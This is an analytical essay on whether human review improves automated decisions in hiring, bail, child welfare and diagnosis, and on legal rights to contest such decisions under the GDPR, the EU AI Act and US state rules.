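Suppose the employer replaces its scoring tool with an AI agent, software that chooses its own steps to carry out a task. The agent takes 400 steps to read the application, look up past projects, email a referee, compare the answers and reject the applicant. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all 400 are right is 0.999^400, or about 67%. About one applicant in three would have a mistake somewhere in their file, though many of the mistakes wouldn't affect the result.

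Having a recruiter approve each step is impractical. At five seconds a step, one applicant would take 33 minutes, and the recruiter would soon be approving steps without reading them. A recruiter who signs only the final rejection could not have caught a mistake at step 212. Blaming that recruiter for the mistake would be as clear a case of the moral crumple zone as blaming the operators at Three Mile Island.

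Review can still be possible when nobody can retrace how the agent reached its decision. Huq points out that human minds are opaque too, and nobody can retrace every thought behind a colleague's judgement. An appeal judge can reach a fresh decision from the evidence without knowing everything the first judge thought, and a recruiter can likewise ignore the agent's 400 steps, read the application and decide. This works as long as the evidence exists independently of the agent. If the rejection was based on the agent's summary of what a referee wrote, the recruiter needs the original email.

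Some steps have effects that no later review can undo. Emailing a referee, for example, may reveal an applicant's job search to their current employer. Requiring a recruiter's approval makes sense for those few steps, where the recruiter can understand what they are being asked to approve and can still prevent the harm by refusing. For the rest, the ICO asks in its draft for an audit trail of the key decision points, which is more useful to a reviewer than a complete log that nobody could read.

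Shutdown helps only if someone notices the problem while the agent is still running, and an agent that can reject 10,000 applicants overnight may finish before anyone arrives at work. The employer can set a limit in advance, such as a pause after every 200 rejections until a recruiter has checked a sample. Whoever sets that limit and decides what the agent may do without approval has more control over the outcome than the recruiter who signs off at the end, and should be held responsible when the outcome is bad.

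## How well people correct automated decisions

In the earlier example, recruiters who reviewed all 9,500 refusals corrected 350 mistakes but made 440 new ones. Whether human override helps depends on how often the system is wrong and how well reviewers can tell its wrong outputs from its correct ones.

### The break-even point

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to interview someone. Call the share of the system's outputs that are wrong e. A reviewer fixes a share c of the wrong outputs and spoils a share s of the correct ones. Override reduces the total number of errors only when

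e × c > (1 − e) × s

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong, an error rate e of 5%. Reviewers who fix 40% of the errors remove 200. If they also spoil 3% of the 9,500 correct outputs, they add 285, and the total rises to 585. These reviewers are about 13 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one, but because there are 19 correct outputs for every error, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely to reduce the number of errors.

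The more accurate the system is, the more selective its reviewers have to be.

| System's error rate | Correct outputs per error | Share of correct outputs that reviewers can spoil and still break even, if they fix 40% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40% |
| 20% | 4 | 10% |
| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |

For yes-or-no decisions, the same condition is met when more than half of all overrides are right. In the example, 200 of the 485 overrides (41%) are right. A deployer can estimate this share by checking a sample of overrides, without knowing the system's error rate.

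The formula gives every error the same weight. If a wrongful refusal does twice as much harm as a wrongful acceptance, and reviewers mostly correct wrongful refusals and mostly introduce wrongful acceptances, then the 200 corrections prevent more harm than the 285 new mistakes cause. Someone has to decide how much worse one error is than the other, and it's better to do this openly than to assume that any human check is an improvement.

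### Trusting the system too much or too little

Automation bias lowers c through errors of omission, in which reviewers overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, and errors of commission, in which they act on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people disregard a system after seeing it make mistakes. It can raise c a little, but it also raises s.

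De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, summarise earlier research on the causes of automation bias and aversion to automated systems. Time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias worse, while having to answer for their decisions makes people less prone to it. People become more averse to a system when they see it repeat a mistake, and less averse when they have some control over it.

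People may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received a recommendation in some cases and not in others. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the software's advice presumably has less to fear if the release goes badly, and teaching judges how the software fails wouldn't change that.

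*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) is the most pessimistic review of the evidence. It covers 41 laws, guidelines, manuals and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 relied on human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None required anyone to test beforehand whether people could oversee the algorithms.

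Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people can't reliably correct automated decisions. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations of an output, which many policies recommend, can lead people to trust the output more even when it is wrong.

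Green therefore argues that oversight rules themselves cause harm, because they reassure the public about systems that agencies should repair or abandon. This research mostly concerns tools much simpler than current AI, so it is better evidence about how people treat advice than about how often today's systems need correcting.

### Child welfare staff and faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of human override comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child welfare hotline have had a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. If the predicted risk that the child will end up in care is high enough, staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

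The county later found that the system had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by reading them as zero, so staff had seen wrong scores. This created an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up on purpose. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had decided up to December 2017.

Staff noticed many of the scores that were too low. Among cases showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into these underrated cases led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15% of investigations into the rest.

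They were worse at resisting scores that were too high. When the system wrongly marked a case for investigation, which staff could skip only with a supervisor's approval, they still investigated 57% of the time, only slightly less than the 66% for all cases with that mark. The need for approval and the fear of leaving a child in danger may have discouraged them from overriding the system.

Two things limit how far the Allegheny findings generalise. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured mistakes against the score the tool should have shown, which could itself be a bad prediction. The faults were also unusually easy to catch, because staff could look up the correct information in the county's records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits who have always had a score may not do as well.

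### Bail judges who override

The evidence on bail judges is much less favourable. In the United States, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, often with a recommendation from an algorithm that predicts the risk of misconduct. Overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed statistical methods to get around this problem and applied them to judges in one American city.

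They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. A judge who overrides at random is as likely to change a correct recommendation as a wrong one, so c equals s and, by the formula, overriding helps only when the algorithm is wrong more than half the time.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and were less likely to overreact to striking events. So override can work even for predictions about people's behaviour, but if every judge is allowed to override the algorithm, most of those judges will do it badly.

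Public pressure doesn't seem to make the other judges good reviewers. In a second study, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) looked at judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct before trial barely changed.

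### Recruiters and biased advice

A system that is accurate on average may still be unfair to particular groups, and lawmakers often rely on human oversight to prevent this. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether such oversight works in an experiment reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025).

1. The researchers asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do as many sums as they could in five minutes, and to decide how much of a loan to pay back. These people served as the job and loan applicants.
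2. They used the results to train two kinds of recommendation tool. The "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The "fair" version left both out.
3. They recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, with advice from one of the tools or with none, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well.

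Without advice, the professionals favoured women. The fair tool removed this preference, and the generic tool turned it into a preference for men. The researchers had told the professionals that relying on the generic tool could lead them to discriminate, but the professionals followed it as readily as the fair one. The fair tool did not remove bias by nationality, and the professionals' own preferences still affected their choices with either tool.

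But the participants often went against the software's advice. Even when a tool rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. Their decisions still took on the software's bias, even though they followed its advice too rarely to benefit from its accuracy.

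Adding up numbers is not much like a real job, and participants saw only the few facts the tool had used. A recruiter who could read the whole application or speak to the applicant might do better.

People seem to defer more when the candidates are equally good. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a more recent University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview. Four were equally qualified, with names and affiliations that signalled their race. The researchers simulated the AI's advice to control its bias, drawing on their earlier study of three common AI systems. With no advice or neutral advice, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. With biased advice, they favoured the same group as the AI up to 90% of the time. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious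 associations.

This result is worrying for hiring, where a shortlist often contains several people with similar qualifications. Each choice looks reasonable by itself and the bias appears only across many choices, so a reviewer who considers one candidate at a time has nothing to correct.

### The average across 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

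The comparisons use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
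| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

So AI advice generally helped people, but people generally didn't improve on an AI that already outperformed them. Supporters and critics of human oversight can both cite these results, depending on what they compare it with. The first row is relevant if a law requires a person to decide. For a deployer considering adding a reviewer to a system that outperforms its staff, the relevant row is the last one, which predicts that accuracy will fall.

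Two tasks from one study show the difference. An AI system was right 73% of the time at identifying birds in photographs and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 81% on the birds alone and 90% with the AI's help. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with help. In terms of the formula, involving people removed a net 17 errors per 100 photographs compared with the AI alone, but added a net four per 100 reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

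Neither explaining the AI's output nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. The experiments all predate current AI systems, which outperform people on many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, a larger share of human reviewers will now fall in the last row of the table.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between these cases is whether the reviewer had information that the system lacked. Allegheny's staff could hear the caller and consult the records. The best judges apparently picked up relevant facts that weren't in the algorithm's data. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw the same few facts as the system and could add only their own opinions about them. A recruiter who sees only the score and a chart of traits is in much the same position.

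How well reviewers correct decisions also depends on whether they find out when they are wrong. In interviews after the experiment, the professionals complained about the lack of such feedback. In hiring, wrong rejections rarely come to light. A recruiter who overrides some of the software's rejections may remember several of those applicants doing badly at interview, but not learn of any good applicants who stayed rejected, and so conclude that the software is usually right to reject people.

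The formula shows that reviewers' corrections are less likely to do more good than harm when errors are rare, even if reviewers stay equally alert. Reviewers probably also become less alert. In a 2005 laboratory study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading job applications is a different task, but a recruiter who has agreed with the software 99 times in a row has a similar reason to stop looking for errors.

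Green argues that organisations contradict themselves when they adopt a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green also argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. That seems right for job performance or reoffending, where the outcome isn't known yet and the reviewer can only make another guess. It is less convincing when the reviewer can check a fact now. For example, a benefits official can see that the software has confused two people with the same name without being better than it at predicting fraud.

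### When the system outperforms the reviewer

The gap in accuracy between AI and people can be wide in medical diagnosis. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose, debate and check diagnoses. It worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

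Suppose one of these physicians reviewed the system's answers to 100 of the difficult cases, 17 of which the system got wrong. If the physician were right on 36% of those 17, which is probably generous because they may be the hardest, they could correct six. But the physician's own diagnosis would be wrong in about 53 of the 83 cases that the system got right, so always overriding the system would lower accuracy from 83% to 36%. To keep accuracy at 83%, the physician would have to accept the system's answer in 47 of those 53 cases and override it in all six where they were right.

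The physicians in Microsoft's study made their own diagnoses instead of checking the system's, so the study didn't measure review. It also leaves out some of what a reviewer could contribute. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site inews24, relays TechCrunch's objection that hospitals usually give cases this difficult to specialists or teams, who weren't part of the comparison. The cases were also simulated, whereas a doctor at the bedside might notice a symptom that nobody typed in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulations did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, plan to study the system with real patients.

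Diagnoses can also be partly checked. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still be able to order the test that confirms it. A physician who reviews this way looks for evidence against the system's answer rather than replacing it with a personal opinion, which keeps s low.

A less accurate diagnostician can still contribute by making different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than either people or AI alone, because their errors differed and partly cancelled out. This supports pooling several opinions, but not giving one doctor the final decision. The models in the study were older than Microsoft's system, and the benefit may shrink as the gap in accuracy between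 people and AI grows.

For an insurer deciding whether to pay for treatment, this evidence suggests having the clinician check that the patient's records are accurate and complete, and that the proposed diagnosis fits them. Asking the clinician for a second opinion on every file would probably make the decisions worse.

### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green's main proposal is to make government agencies prove that oversight works before they introduce a system. An agency would first justify using the algorithm at all. It would then test how people work with it, starting with members of the public in a laboratory and moving on to the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, and the agency would keep monitoring the results afterwards.

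Green proposes that the amount of human involvement to test should depend on the decision. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let the algorithm make most of the decision. If it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would have people decide alone. People should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless experiments show that the algorithm improves their decisions.

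None of the 41 policies required such a test, so there is no record of how well requiring one works. The tests are clearly feasible, though. An employer that had run the Joint Research Centre's experiment on its own recruiters would have learned that it couldn't rely on them to stop the generic tool's bias.

A convincing test has to be fairly large, however. Suppose recruiters review 100 wrong outputs and 1,000 correct ones, and they fix 40 of the wrong ones and spoil 30 of the correct ones. Allowing for chance, the true share of correct outputs they spoil could be anywhere from about 2% to 4%. If 5% of all outputs are wrong, the recruiters break even when they spoil 2.1% of the correct ones, so even 1,100 files wouldn't quite settle whether they do more harm than good. The employer also needs to know which outputs were wrong, but it has no performance records for people it never hired.

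Green mentions a simpler change, which is to have people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion. This has some experimental support, but it requires people to read every file properly, so the employer loses most of the time it hoped to save.

### Sampled audits and planted errors

A deployer can also measure oversight while the system is in use. To do this, it takes a random sample of decisions, including those where the reviewer agreed with the software, and has a second person decide each case without seeing the score or the first decision. The results give rough estimates of e, c and s. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of decisions that people and AI make together, and showing reviewers data on their own performance and biases.

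Such audits would provide the missing feedback, but there is little direct evidence that they improve later decisions. The election study suggests that scrutiny can change people's decisions without making them more accurate. But voters could see only a judge's occasional bad release, while an auditor can tell a recruiter about both candidates wrongly accepted and candidates wrongly rejected.

The bail results suggest that audits could also help a deployer choose who reviews disputed files. If one reviewer in ten is good at overriding, the deployer could find those people and send the files to them. The deployer would need a lot of data on each reviewer. Someone who gets 12 out of 20 overrides right looks better than average, but a person flipping a coin would do at least that well about a quarter of the time.

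Planted errors are quicker to score because the deployer knows the right answer in advance. Airport security services already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags. An employer could invent a well-qualified applicant, have the system reject them, and see whether the recruiter objects. The fault in Allegheny County amounted to an accidental test of this kind, and it showed that the county's staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high.

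Planting mistakes also makes them less rare, which should help reviewers stay alert, although the evidence for this comes mostly from visual search tasks. The main weakness is that a deployer can only plant mistakes it has thought of. Recruiters may catch every planted mistake about an invented applicant with perfect qualifications and still miss a mistake about a real applicant who described relevant experience in unusual words. Obvious planted mistakes would therefore make oversight look better than it is.

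### Sending only uncertain cases to people

The formula suggests reviewing the cases in which the system is most likely to be wrong. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions with 500 errors, suppose the system can identify its 1,000 least certain outputs, and that these contain 300 of the errors. The same reviewers, who fix 40% of errors and spoil 3% of correct outputs, would remove 120 errors and add 21, reducing the total from 500 to 401. Reviewing all 10,000 decisions raised the total to 585 and took ten times as much work.

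The reviewers will probably perform worse on difficult cases. But even if they wrongly change 9% of the correct outputs in this group, they will add 63 errors, which is fewer than they correct.

The evidence for dividing cases between people and AI is promising but limited. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a method for splitting medical cases between full automation and human experts, which gave more accurate diagnoses than either alone. They also describe systems that learn when to hand a case to a person, based on the likely accuracy of both the person and the model. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned parts of a task to people and AI in advance. On average, the combinations did better than either alone (g = +0.22), but the result was not statistically significant.

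This approach depends on the system's confidence being lower where it is more likely to be wrong. That might not have been true in Allegheny County, because a system that treats missing information as zero has no basis for lowering its confidence when information is missing. In the example, the other 9,000 decisions still contain 200 errors that no reviewer would see. Random audits would catch a few, and the rest would be found only if the people affected objected.

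## The right to contest an automated decision

The people an automated system decides about are the most likely to notice its mistakes. The applicant with 58 points knows more about their own work history than the recruiter knows or the software has on record, and a right to contest the decision lets them use that knowledge. The right works only if five things happen.

1. Notice: the applicant finds out that software played a part in the rejection.
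2. Reasons: the applicant learns enough about the decision to say what is wrong with it.
3. Channel: the applicant can send an objection to someone who has to deal with it.
4. Reviewer: a person with the power to change the result considers the objection.
5. Remedy: if the objection is right, the applicant gets something useful, such as an interview or money.

A person gets a remedy only if all five of these steps succeed, so a law can be generous about one step and still help few people. Suppose each step succeeds for 80% of the 700 suitable people whom the employer's tool wrongly refused. Then about 229 of them, or 33% (0.8^5), get a remedy. Perfect explanations would raise the figure to 41%, while a complete lack of notice would cut it to almost nothing.

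| Law | Notice | Reasons | Way to challenge | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR | When collecting the data | How the system used the person's data, on request | A person intervenes, hears the applicant's side and considers the challenge | Regulators and affected people |
| UK GDPR | As in the EU, plus information about the decision | Similar, but British courts needn't follow EU rulings | As in the EU | Regulator and affected people |
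| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Under a separate article of the Act | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | None | Mainly regulators |
| US credit law | After a refusal | The main reasons | Dispute errors in the credit report | Regulators and affected people |
| Colorado's Act | A public notice before, a personal one within 30 days after | The system's role, and on request the kinds and sources of data | Correct facts; human review where "commercially reasonable" | Attorney General |
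| California's rules | Before use | The system's logic and output, on request | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | State authorities |

### Finding out in time

Under the GDPR, an employer that makes solely automated decisions has to say so when it collects the data, usually in a privacy notice that few applicants read. Britain's Article 22C also requires organisations to give people information about the automated decisions taken about them. *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, by the law firm Travers Smith, summarises this as telling people that the organisation uses an automated process. An applicant could reasonably argue that Article 22C requires more than that, because it refers to decisions about that person and a privacy notice is the same for everyone.

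California requires the fullest advance notice. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a business has to describe which personal information affects the output, what part a human plays in the decision, and how it would decide about someone who opted out. Colorado lets deployers post a general notice in advance and give the details only to people who get a bad outcome.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an older American law, gives people the best-timed chance to contest a decision. Before an employer rejects an applicant because of a background report, it must send them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights, so they can point out a mistake while the job is still open. The requirement covers only reports from outside agencies, and lawyers disagree about whether a software vendor's hiring score counts as one.

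### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company has to explain about an automated decision (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency for meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment, which Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to. The agency resisted, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret.

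The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step wouldn't satisfy this, because an ordinary person couldn't understand it. The court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. It based the entitlement to an explanation partly on the right to contest in Article 22, since nobody can effectively challenge a decision they don't understand.

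The court held that if an agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides what the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, and the court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exception.

The woman who asked SCHUFA how it weighted the factors in her score, and was refused, would have a stronger case after this ruling. She still might not get the weights, but SCHUFA could not decide that itself. The ruling's practical value is less certain, because the Austrian customer had to go through a regulator, several courts and years of litigation to establish what she was entitled to know about a phone company's credit check, and few people would do that over €10 a month.

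### Article 86 and its start date

The GDPR ruling helps only if the decision was solely automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final choice. Someone who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A manager who rejects people after looking at their scores would therefore owe them an explanation. Article 86 doesn't entitle them to a review of the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation.

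It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Most of the Act took effect on 2 August 2026. An amendment passed that summer postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, which does not include Article 86 but does include the rule that classifies hiring tools as high-risk. That rule starts to apply on 2 December 2027. An employer could argue that no hiring tool is legally high-risk until then, so nobody can ask for an explanation. A rejected applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring. The applicant's reading fits the structure of the Act slightly better, but the employer's is plausible enough that many employers will wait.

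### Reasons specific enough to dispute

An explanation can be true but useless for challenging a decision. For example, a hypothetical lender gives applicants 2 points for every £1,000 of income and 3 for every year at their address, deducts 10 for each recent missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least 56 points. An applicant who earns £27,000, has lived at the same address for two years and has one missed payment on file scores 54 + 6 − 10 = 50. The lender refuses the loan, but the missed payment is a mistake by the applicant's bank.

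The least useful explanation only lists categories of data, such as "We considered your income, address history and credit record." A lender could send the same sentence to everyone it accepted. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment by graduate student Kerry Thornhill on Colorado's rules, gives the example of a job applicant who is told that an employer considered "employment information" and so has nothing to investigate. The applicant would have several things to check if told that the employer recorded four months' relevant experience and wanted twelve.

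American credit law requires a lender to state the specific principal reasons for a refusal. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the rule describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who narrowly passed, or with the average for all applicants.

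| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54 | 56 | 2 | 64 | 10 |
| Time at address | 6 | 12 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −10 | 0 | −3 | 7 |

The first method ranks the short time at the address as the main reason and omits the missed payment. The second ranks income first and the missed payment next. The lender can honestly send a letter based on either method, but only the second letter would lead the applicant to the bank's mistake.

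A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the person's data, ideally the smallest one, that would have changed the result. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain a decision without revealing the model, and the Court of Justice suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet case. The lender in this example could write, "With £3,000 more income you would have been accepted." That is correct, because the extra 6 points would bring the total to 56.

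Two more years at the address, or no missed payment, would also have changed the decision. Which of these changes is "smallest" depends on how one compares pounds with years, and the lender decides how to compare them. An applicant who hears only about income will try to earn more, or give up, and the bank's mistake will stay on file. The counterfactual is good advice for someone whose data is right, provided the lender doesn't change its formula in the meantime. It is much less reliable as a basis for a challenge, and it treats the 56-point cut-off as given.

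Counterfactuals work even less well for the job applicant. With an adaptability rating of 54 instead of 50, they would have scored 60.4 and passed. But the rating is the software's estimate, so the counterfactual contains no fact that the applicant could check.

The borrower needs the data the lender used and the rule it applied. "One missed payment, March 2026, minus 10 points" would expose the error at once. Colorado came fairly close to requiring this in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), an August draft that the state revised before adopting it. If a score was a main reason for the outcome, the deployer had to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. It also had to name any factor that led to automatic refusal, and it broke the rule if it couldn't explain how the software had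 influenced the decision. Under the draft, however, "the applicant's credit score and length of employment" counted as a specific enough reason, even though it doesn't state how long the applicant had been employed or how long they needed to have been.

Businesses object that this much detail gives away their models. Crenshaw asked Colorado to let deployers disclose the kinds of data behind a score but keep the score itself private, arguing that people could use scores to work out a model's logic or to commit fraud. This is a real risk for simple models. Three borrowers with different circumstances who knew the general form of the invented lender's formula could compare their scores and calculate all its weights. Most real models are far harder to copy, and Colorado's Act already excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology. The Act also protects trade secrets if the deployer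 tells the person it is withholding something. Unlike the EU's court, it doesn't require the deployer to show the secret to anyone independent.

Crenshaw also objected to naming every source of the data, including those further back than the deployer's direct supplier. Tracing them can be expensive. But if a data broker got the false record of a missed payment from a bank, correcting only the lender's copy leaves the error in the data the broker sells to other lenders.

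### Getting the decision reconsidered

When someone contests a decision under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, the organisation normally has a month to respond, but the article doesn't specify who should consider the challenge, what standard to apply, or what to do if the person is right. Britain's Article 22C leaves much the same gaps, although ministers can add safeguards by regulation. Since 19 June 2026, British organisations have also had to run a complaints procedure for data protection matters and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. This gives the applicant a second way to object, even if the employer denies that its decision was automated.

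Colorado is more exact about timing. According to Staney, the adopted rules give a deployer 30 days to send the disclosure, 15 to answer a request for more information, and 45 to complete a human review. An applicant who needed the extra information before asking for a review could wait 90 days, even if they replied at once. An employer that hires apprentices once a year would probably have filled all 100 places by then. The August draft required deployers to suspend a bad outcome during the review "where possible", which would help a tenant facing eviction more than a rejected job applicant.

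The August draft listed seven factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the harm to the person, the cost of the review and the deployer's size. It put the burden of proof on the deployer, and presumed that a review was reasonable when someone faced a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. A rejected applicant for one apprenticeship among many would struggle to qualify for that presumption, and an employer with 9,500 refusals could argue that reviewing them would cost too much.

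### California's opt-out trade

People in California can refuse to have software make a significant decision about them, and the business must then use another process. Colorado provides human review but no such opt-out. However, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, notes that a business in California can avoid offering the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer.

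How much applicants lose in this trade depends on why they object to the software. An appeal afterwards is a poor substitute for someone who thinks a machine shouldn't judge them at all, but it may be as good or better for someone who only wants the right result. Suppose recruiters read 500 applications under either system. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants opted out at random, the tool would have wrongly refused about 35 of them. If 500 of the refused applicants appealed at random, about 37 would have a good case. Appeals do clearly better only if people can tell whether the tool misjudged them, which again depends on the reasons they are given.

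The employer in this example may not have to offer either. Zweifel-Keegan points out an exception for software that a business uses solely to assess someone's ability to perform when making a hiring or admissions decision, if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The employer would say that its personality assessment meets those conditions. A rejected applicant would want to dispute whether the assessment works, but the employer decides that first.

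### Four kinds of contest procedure

Kaminski and Urban's article, which draws on the American tradition of due process, is the most thorough attempt to say what a right to contest should contain. They classify contest procedures by whether the law sets out detailed steps or a broad standard that the organisation fills in, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also a substantive right, meaning a ground on which the person is entitled to win. They illustrate the four combinations with existing laws.

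| | Procedure only | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Broad standard | The GDPR's right to contest automated decisions | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |
| Detailed steps | US copyright takedowns | US credit card billing disputes |

Under the right to be forgotten, someone can ask a search engine to remove results about them. The search engine has to balance the person's privacy against the public's interest, but the law at least specifies those two interests. Under American copyright law, if a platform takes down a user's video, the user can file a counter-notice, and the platform must restore the video within 14 working days unless the copyright owner sues. That procedure has clear steps and deadlines, but the platform doesn't decide who was right.

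Individuals have the most protection in billing disputes. A cardholder has 60 days to report an error in writing. The card company must acknowledge the letter within 30 days and resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and it can't try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime. If there was an error, the company must correct it.

The GDPR requires little by comparison. An employer could have a competent person read the applicant's objection, then reject it for any reason that doesn't break another law. A hiring law modelled on billing disputes might entitle an applicant who proves a factual error within 30 days to a new score, and to an interview if that score passes. Such a law would be easy to follow and enforce, but it would work only for errors that are easy to prove. No similar rule could settle whether someone is adaptable, and for questions like that a broad standard may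 be the best a legislature can do.

### Facts, application and the rule itself

Thornhill's job applicant, who has four recorded months of experience against a requirement of 12, could object in three ways. The record may be wrong because the applicant worked for 14 months. The employer may have misapplied its own requirement, for instance by ignoring part-time work that should have counted. Or the requirement may be bad because people with four months' experience do the job just as well.

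Most rights cover the first objection, and some cover the second. A dispute with an American credit bureau concerns the accuracy of the file. Colorado's right to correction also covers factual errors, but the General Assembly expressly excluded opinions, predictions and scores. The applicant with 58 points can correct a wrong employment date but can't demand a different adaptability rating. The August draft required the decision to be made again after the data was corrected, and the person to be told the result, so a correction could at least change the score indirectly.

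Human review goes further, as three examples in the August draft show. In the first, a landlord's software counts lease violations that the tenant had been cleared of. The reviewer should look at the tenant's evidence, because running the software again wouldn't help. In the second, the software predicts that a tenant with a spotless record won't pay. The reviewer should investigate the software, repair it and repeat the decision, or make a new decision from the evidence. In the third, a shop's software refuses someone a credit card because their credit score is below the cut-off. The reviewer checks that the software worked as intended and confirms the refusal. After that, "no further review is necessary", so nobody has to consider whether the cut-off is sensible.

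There is a fair argument for stopping there, since a clerk who handles complaints shouldn't rewrite lending policy over one customer's objection, and a lender needs to treat its other customers the same way. But in the example of the 9,500 refusals, the choice of threshold and weights caused far more wrong refusals than typing errors did. The main legal route to challenge a rule itself is discrimination law, which doesn't help people the tool misjudges for reasons unconnected to sex, race or another protected characteristic.

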